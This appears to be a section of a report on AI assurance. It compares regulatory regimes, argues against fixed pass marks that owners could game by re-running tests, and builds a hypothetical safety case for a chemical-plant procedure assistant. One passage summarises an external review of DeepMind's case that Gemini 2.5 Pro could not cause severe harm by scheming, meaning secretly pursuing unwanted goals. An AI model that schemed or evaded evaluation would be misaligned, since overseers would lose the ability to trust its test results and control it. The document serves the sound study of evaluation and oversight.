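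ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, covers how organisations manage AI. To be certified, an organisation needs policies, assigned responsibilities, a process for assessing risks and impacts, internal audits and evidence that it corrects problems. An outside auditor checks that these exist and that staff follow them. One control requires the organisation to define and document how it verifies its AI systems and the criteria it applies.

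A hospital could therefore be certified while using a bad model. Suppose it decides that its procedure assistant must answer 60 per cent of dosing questions correctly, tests it every quarter, records the results and reports any failure to the board. An auditor could approve this process without asking the model about procedure 14, even though nurses would get a wrong or missing answer to two dosing questions in five.

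The certificate still has some value, because an organisation that records its tests and names the person responsible is more likely to notice when a retrained model has got worse. But a buyer or regulator should also ask for the test results, and for proof that they come from the version now in use.

### The regimes side by side

The table describes each rule in isolation. A contract can make a voluntary standard compulsory, and other laws, such as those on data protection and medical negligence, apply alongside all of them.

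| Regime | Binding or voluntary | Independent review | Testing on local data | Re-testing after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, modified general-purpose model | Binding above the computation limit | AI Office can request documents | Not required | Evaluation only for models with systemic risk |
| EU AI Act, high-risk system | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Notified body for many medical devices; self-assessment for most listed uses | Data must suit the intended setting | New assessment after a substantial modification |
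| US medical devices | Law binding; guidance advisory | FDA reviews most higher-risk devices before sale | Possible under an authorised plan | As the plan sets out, or a new application for significant changes outside it |
| NHS standard DCB0160 | Binding on NHS bodies in England | Clinical safety officer, usually internal | Hazards assessed for the local use | Hazards reconsidered after changes |
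| US banks, SR 26-2 | Advisory; excludes generative AI | Effective challenge, often internal | Comparison with the bank's own outcomes | Depends on the model and the change |
| US defence, Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the department, for weapons | Senior officials and military testers | Realistic operating conditions | Regression tests of safety features |
| UK defence, JSP 936 | Binding within the ministry | Mainly internal | Team decides, according to the use | Risk management throughout the system's life |
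| NIST profile | Voluntary | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested after fine-tuning or adding retrieval |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Auditor certifies the management system | Organisation decides | Organisation decides |

None of these regimes sets a maximum rate of invented answers for a language model, or a maximum canary exposure or membership-inference hit rate. They also don't specify how many questions a private test needs, how closely a model grader must agree with experts, or how many documents to hold out. The EU Act comes closest by requiring a threshold before testing starts, but it lets the provider choose the number. The FDA can refuse a plan whose acceptance criteria are too weak, but it judges each device individually, and most of the evidence stays confidential.

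### Should there be fixed pass marks?

Fixed pass marks appeal most where outsiders can't read the documents. A patient can't judge a hospital's private test, but could understand that the model met a national limit of one dangerous dosing error in a thousand. A common limit would also make it harder for an owner to lower its standard after a disappointing test, when it has already spent money and the launch date is near. Developers would know the target in advance, and small organisations without a statistician would not have to set their own limit.

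Regulators already set different limits for different products, and could do the same here by limiting the rates of a few narrow, serious errors. The usual objection is that uses differ too much, since an error rate that would be tolerable in a search of old meeting minutes could kill patients if it applied to drug doses. That only rules out a single limit for every use.

A harder problem is that an error rate depends on the test as well as the model. GPT-5.4's score on Wnuan suggests that an owner could fill a test with questions any good model can answer without the documents. A grader that misses about a third of unsupported answers, as Wnuan's did, can also put a model's measured error rate under the limit when its true rate is above it.

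A pass mark without a rule on sample size is also easy to game. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent, and a model gives a dangerous answer to 2 per cent of questions. In a test of 50 independent questions, it has a $0.98^{50}$, or 36 per cent, chance of making no mistake at all. If the owner privately tries five different sets of 50 questions, the chance that at least one comes back perfect is

$$1-(1-0.364)^5 \approx 0.90.$$

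The owner could then submit that set and report a rate of zero.

Regulators would probably do better to prescribe a test method before setting pass marks. They could require owners to register the test before running it, hold out documents, have experts mark a random sample, and report the upper limit of the error rate instead of the observed rate. They could add pass marks later, for particular errors in particular settings, once they had comparable results from enough organisations to know what good models achieve. If they set a pass mark first, they risk choosing one that every model meets or that none can.

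Leakage may be easier to regulate this way than invention. Every owner could plant the same number of canaries, generated the same way and repeated equally often, in a test copy of its model, then run the same attack. The difficulty of that test would depend much less on the owner's documents, so a common limit would mean roughly the same thing in a bank and a hospital. The test would miss some leaks, because a model that reveals few of these random codes can still reveal a patient's diagnosis. Training a test copy also costs money, and a small clinic might reasonably prefer to keep its patients' notes out of training.

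## From test results to a decision to deploy

Once the owner has run these tests, somebody must use the scores to decide whether to deploy the model, restrict it or leave it switched off. An assurance case is a written argument that the results justify a particular use. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that uses evidence and reasoning to show that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

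### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

The case has a top-level claim about one system and one use, sub-claims that together should establish it, and evidence for the sub-claims, such as test results. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports each sub-claim and why the sub-claims add up to the top-level claim. A folder of test reports contains the evidence without the reasoning, so a reader can't learn from it why scoring 90 per cent on 300 questions makes an assistant fit for the night shift.

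*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the claims, arguments and evidence in safety cases into types and assembles them into templates for common problems, such as frequent model updates. The most useful type for a private model is the constrained claim, which holds only within stated limits, such as text questions from authorised employees about internal documents. The paper also reviews 112 studies and finds that safety cases often claim a system is no worse than another without establishing how safe the other one is. At most a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring after deployment.

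In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied a method from Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) to a draft argument that a model could not help cyberattackers. Engineers using this method search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt part of the argument. For example, they might look for reasons to doubt that a high test score shows an assistant knows a factory's current procedures.

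- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim. For example, an operator produces an answer taken from a withdrawn procedure.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. The model grader may have passed wrong answers, so the score is too high.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but breaks its link to the claim. If the test questions were close copies of training questions, a high score shows little about the questions operators ask.

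Barrett and colleagues also write down the assumption behind each step as a side-claim. For example, a successful rehearsal of an emergency shutdown is good evidence about a real one only if staff would behave the same way under pressure. Stating that assumption gives reviewers something definite to challenge. A claim affected by a defeater (a specific reason to doubt it) counts as unsupported, as does every claim that depends on it, until somebody refutes the defeater or the owner accepts what is left of it as a minor residual doubt.

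### A hypothetical plant assistant

Suppose a chemical plant has trained an open model on its operating procedures so that operators can ask about them in the control room. The plant and its results are invented, and the numbers are illustrations, not recommended limits. The top claim is:

> Until 31 March, qualified operators on the distillation unit can use version 3 of the assistant to look up procedures during normal running, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers will lead an operator to act on a dangerous error.

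A dangerous error is one that could injure someone, release chemicals or disable a safety system. The claim doesn't cover emergencies, other units or later versions, because the plant hasn't tested any of them.

| Sub-claim | Acceptance rule | Defeater most likely to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: it knows the current procedures | On one question from each of 300 procedures, at least 90% fully correct and no dangerous errors | Operators ask shorter, vaguer questions than the test does |
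| Invention: it says so when the procedures have no answer | No invented answers to 150 such questions | The grader accepts plausible inventions |
| Refusal: it won't help anyone bypass a safety system without authority | Refuses at least 97% of 200 improper requests and at most 3% of 200 similar legitimate ones | An operator works up to the request over several messages |
| Leakage: it doesn't reveal the site's security files | On 500 questions about them, at most 5 more right answers than the base model | A maintenance procedure quotes a door code from a security file |
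| Data integrity: it was trained only on approved, current documents | Every file matches the document register, and 300 sampled training answers contain no errors | The approved procedure is out of date because staff changed the process and nobody revised it |

The five sub-claims do not establish the top claim on their own. A test with no dangerous errors in 300 questions shows that the error rate is probably below about 1 per cent, which is ten times the limit in the top claim. The plant therefore adds a side-claim that operators check at least nine in ten answers against the official document and notice any dangerous error when they do. The rate of unnoticed errors is then at most $0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$.

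This multiplication assumes that operators check dangerous answers as often as safe ones. But operators may not check a wrong pressure that looks plausible. The plant has to watch them at work to find out, because testing the model alone can't show which answers they check.

The evidence also has to suit where people will use the system. In *Verification of the learned model*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson give the example of a self-driving car, for which coping with changes in weather matters more than coping with changes in image contrast. For the plant, testing the abbreviations that the night shift types is probably more useful than testing random spelling mistakes.

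The probability that the whole case holds can be much lower than the probability of each sub-claim. If the plant were 95 per cent sure of each of its five sub-claims, and the doubts were independent, it would be $0.95^5$, or 77 per cent, sure of them all. If the doubts might be related, the figure could be as low as 75 per cent. Barrett and colleagues did similar calculations for a seven-part fragment of a case. To be 95 per cent sure of the whole fragment, they would have needed to be about 99.3 per cent sure of each part, which they considered very hard to achieve.

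Such calculations are better for finding the weakest part of a case than for deciding whether to deploy. In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 safety practitioners viewed numerical confidence negatively and only one viewed it positively. A 95 per cent interval from a test isn't a sufficient basis for that decision either, because it accounts for luck in which questions came up but not for the chance that they were the wrong kind of question.

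### When one sub-claim fails

Suppose the assistant invents answers to 9 (6 per cent) of the 150 questions that the procedures don't cover. The claim about invented answers has failed, so the top claim has lost its support. Relaxing the rule after seeing the result would defeat the rule's purpose. The plant can either retrain the model or keep it and make a weaker claim about it.

A narrower claim might cover only answers that cite a passage from the current procedures. The software would display the passage beside the answer and withhold any answer without one. The plant would then need evidence that the search finds either the right passage or none, that the answer agrees with the passage, and that operators read the passage. The claim would most likely fail when the software cites a genuine passage about the wrong equipment, such as the twin of the pump that the operator asked about, and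 the citation could make that mistake more convincing.

The plant would need new questions to test this arrangement, since its engineers have now seen the old ones. It would also have to repeat the knowledge test, because retrieved passages can make an adapted model's answers worse, as they did for Wnuan's final model. Operators would lose some useful answers, especially to questions that no single passage covers.

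Other failures call for different restrictions. If the assistant failed the leakage test, the plant could limit it to staff who may read the security files. Restricting use would help less if the assistant failed the refusal test, because someone who wants to bypass a safety system is unlikely to respect a narrower list of permitted uses. The plant would have to use separate software to block requests for such help, or leave the assistant switched off.

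### Independent review without taking documents away

An outsider can examine much of the argument without reading any procedures. Six reviewers did this for Google DeepMind's published case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing goals its developers don't want). According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the work took about four person-months and involved little contact with the company. The reviewers found that the case didn't define severe harm. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

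They then challenged the premise that causing severe harm would take exceptional stealth, citing public cases in which ordinary mistakes had been enough, such as the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024. The plant could similarly give outsiders its claims, acceptance rules and known defeaters while withholding the contents of the procedures.

A reviewer needs access to the site to check the evidence. The following arrangements could provide that access, but each still requires outsiders to trust someone.

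The plant could clear an outside engineer to read the procedures on its premises. She could check the reference answers and look for exceptions that the test writers missed. Outsiders would have to trust her competence and independence, since she couldn't publish the passages behind her conclusions. They would have more reason to trust her if a regulator or insurer had chosen her.

The reviewer could run her own tests on the plant's machines and take away only the totals. The test machine might hold a different model from the one in the control room, so she could compare cryptographic fingerprints of the weights, prompts and search index on both machines. If another company hosted the model, she would have to take that company's word about the weights.

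**Sealed test sets.** The reviewer could write questions on site before training starts and lock them in an encrypted file. The plant would keep the file, and she would keep the key until the day of the test. A fingerprint of the file, like the dataset commitments described earlier, would show whether anyone had changed the questions, but not whether someone had photographed them or staff who helped write them had talked about them. The first test would also leave a copy of the questions on the plant's machines, so a second test would need new ones.

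The reviewer could put the scores, the date and the fingerprints of the model, test and settings into one record and sign it with a cryptographic key that only she holds. Anyone could then confirm that nobody had altered the record. They would still have to trust that she marked the answers correctly and kept her key safe.

Even with all four arrangements, the plant could run many tests in private and invite the reviewer only after a good one. She should therefore ask for a log of every test the plant ran, including those it abandoned.

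### Trials beside human work

The plant could begin with a shadow trial, in which operators keep asking the shift engineer their questions and the assistant answers the same questions, but nobody in the control room sees its answers. Experts would mark both sets of answers against the procedures. At 200 questions a day, the trial would collect 3,000 questions in 15 days. Marking the assistant's answers would take 150 hours at three minutes each.

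Suppose three of those answers contain dangerous errors, a rate of 0.1 per cent. If the questions are independent, the plant can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 0.26 per cent. This is much lower than the 1 per cent limit from the first test. The top claim would now hold even if operators checked only two answers in three.

In a second stage, operators on one shift could see the answers while the engineer remained on duty. The plant could not measure how often operators check the answers until this stage. It should write down the conditions for expanding or stopping the trial before the first stage begins, when nobody has a result to defend.

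The engineer's answers provide a baseline, since people also misremember procedures. Lee, Zhu and colleagues used a human baseline to assess a government purchasing system in which GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score each bid. On 200 artificial bids, the two reviewers' scores were inconsistent by 2.8 per cent when one was GPT-4o and by 3.0 per cent when both were people. Both figures were below the acceptance limit of 5 per cent, and the researchers conclude that the system can be adopted safely.

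The evidence doesn't justify that much confidence. Their method calls for a limit on the difference between the two arrangements, but they applied the 5 per cent limit to the 2.8 per cent itself. A system with 4.9 per cent inconsistency would also have passed, despite being much less consistent than two people. Reviewers can also agree on a wrong score, just as the plant's engineer and its assistant might both give last year's pressure. Experts therefore need to mark both answers against the current procedure.

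### Sampling live answers for a rare error

After the trial, experts can mark only a sample of the assistant's answers. If 0.1 per cent of answers contain a dangerous error, experts must mark about 3,000 random answers to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such error. At 20 answers a day, that takes about 150 days.

A single dangerous error doesn't show that the assistant has got worse, because the trial already found a few. Suppose the plant wants to detect a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. In 1,350 random answers, it should expect 1.35 dangerous errors at the old rate and 6.75 at the new one. The number found will roughly follow a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If the plant raises an alarm at the fourth error, then

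$$P(\text{alarm at } 0.1\%) \approx 0.05, \qquad P(\text{alarm at } 0.5\%) \approx 0.90.$$

This gives a reasonable balance between false alarms and missed alarms, but marking 1,350 answers at 20 a day takes 68 days. At the higher rate, the assistant would give about one dangerous answer a day, so dozens would probably reach operators before the alarm was raised.

Checking suspicious answers first is much faster. Software could flag any answer with a pressure, temperature or valve number that doesn't appear in the relevant procedure. If it flagged 5 per cent of answers and caught 70 per cent of the dangerous errors, the error rate among flagged answers would be

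$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.7}{0.05} = 1.4\%.$$

Experts would then need to mark only about 213 flagged answers for a 95 per cent chance of finding a dangerous error. At ten flagged answers a day, that would take about three weeks. They should still mark some randomly chosen answers, because the software would miss the other 30 per cent of dangerous errors. Operators also need an easy way to report a bad answer, and the plant should investigate each dangerous error without waiting for a fourth.

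### When to test again

Lee, Zhu and colleagues propose a template for systems that change often. Its claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. The evidence is a controlled update process that lets the owner restore the old version, a comparison of the new version with the old one, and live measurements that stay within limits set in advance. The plant could decide beforehand which tests each kind of change requires.

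| Change | Minimum new tests |
|---|---|
| The plant revises one procedure | Questions about that procedure, including whether the assistant still gives the old value |
| New search software or access rules | Knowledge, invention and leakage |
| New standing instructions or settings | Refusal, invention and a sample of knowledge questions |
| Retrained weights | All five sub-claims |
| New base model | All five sub-claims, after a fresh search for defeaters |

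Until the plant retrains the model on a revised procedure, the software could direct questions about that procedure to the current document. A hosted model may also change without notice. Running the same few dozen questions every night would give the plant some chance of detecting such a change.

The template's requirement of no statistically significant loss compared with the previous version is too weak for a small test. Suppose that, on a 100-question test, a new version loses 13 right answers and gains 5. Its score falls 8 points, but the margin of error is 8.3 points, so the loss isn't statistically significant. The plant should instead require evidence that any loss is smaller than a stated amount, such as 2 points. It should also compare each version with the one it first approved. Otherwise, five updates could each lose an acceptable 1.5 points and together lose 7.5.

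The case also needs an expiry date, even if nobody knowingly changes the assistant. *Lessons from External Review* recommends that reviewers ask how long a case is valid and why. It also says that DeepMind's case should have specified what behaviour would invalidate it. The plant's case could be invalidated by a confirmed leak from the security files or an alarm from the sampling of live answers.

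### Confirmation bias and the replies

A team that has to argue that its own assistant is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticised safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). According to *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, her paper attracted attention for stating that some industries that use safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. That comparison is weak evidence against safety cases, because offshore drilling is dangerous however a company documents it.

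A British Nimrod military aircraft was lost in Afghanistan in 2006. The accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor and described a "culture of paper safety", according to MIT's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*.

In the mailing-list message *NYTimes*, Leveson (2014) argued that following a prescribed process avoids confirmation bias because the company doesn't choose what to show the regulator. This is a good argument where engineers know which process works, but they don't know that for adapted models. Even under a prescribed process, somebody would have to choose the test questions.

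Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk, but reject some other objections, including the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. That objection is harder to dismiss for AI. Feakins and colleagues say that safety cases for the most advanced models have mainly been used to justify a finished system. They note that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, not just because test planes didn't crash. The plant could start its safety case before training. If it then suspected that a procedure was outdated, it could keep that file out of the training data.

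Feakins and colleagues also discuss an objection from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risks throughout development. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because both sides oppose writing a document to support a decision the developer has already made.

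Barrett and colleagues rely on challengers to counter the bias. The team making the case attacks it first, followed by others in the organisation and then by outsiders. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a court, where the prosecution's bias offsets the defence's. They cite an outside review that found a missile defence system could launch by accident, a flaw its builders had missed. Such examples are encouraging, but they don't show how often challengers succeed.

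*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that having an official critic can also become a formality. The plant's challenger should therefore have the power to delay the release, and shouldn't report to the manager responsible for the launch date. The plant could also deliberately put a fault in a draft of the case, such as a test question copied from the training data, to see whether the challenger finds it.
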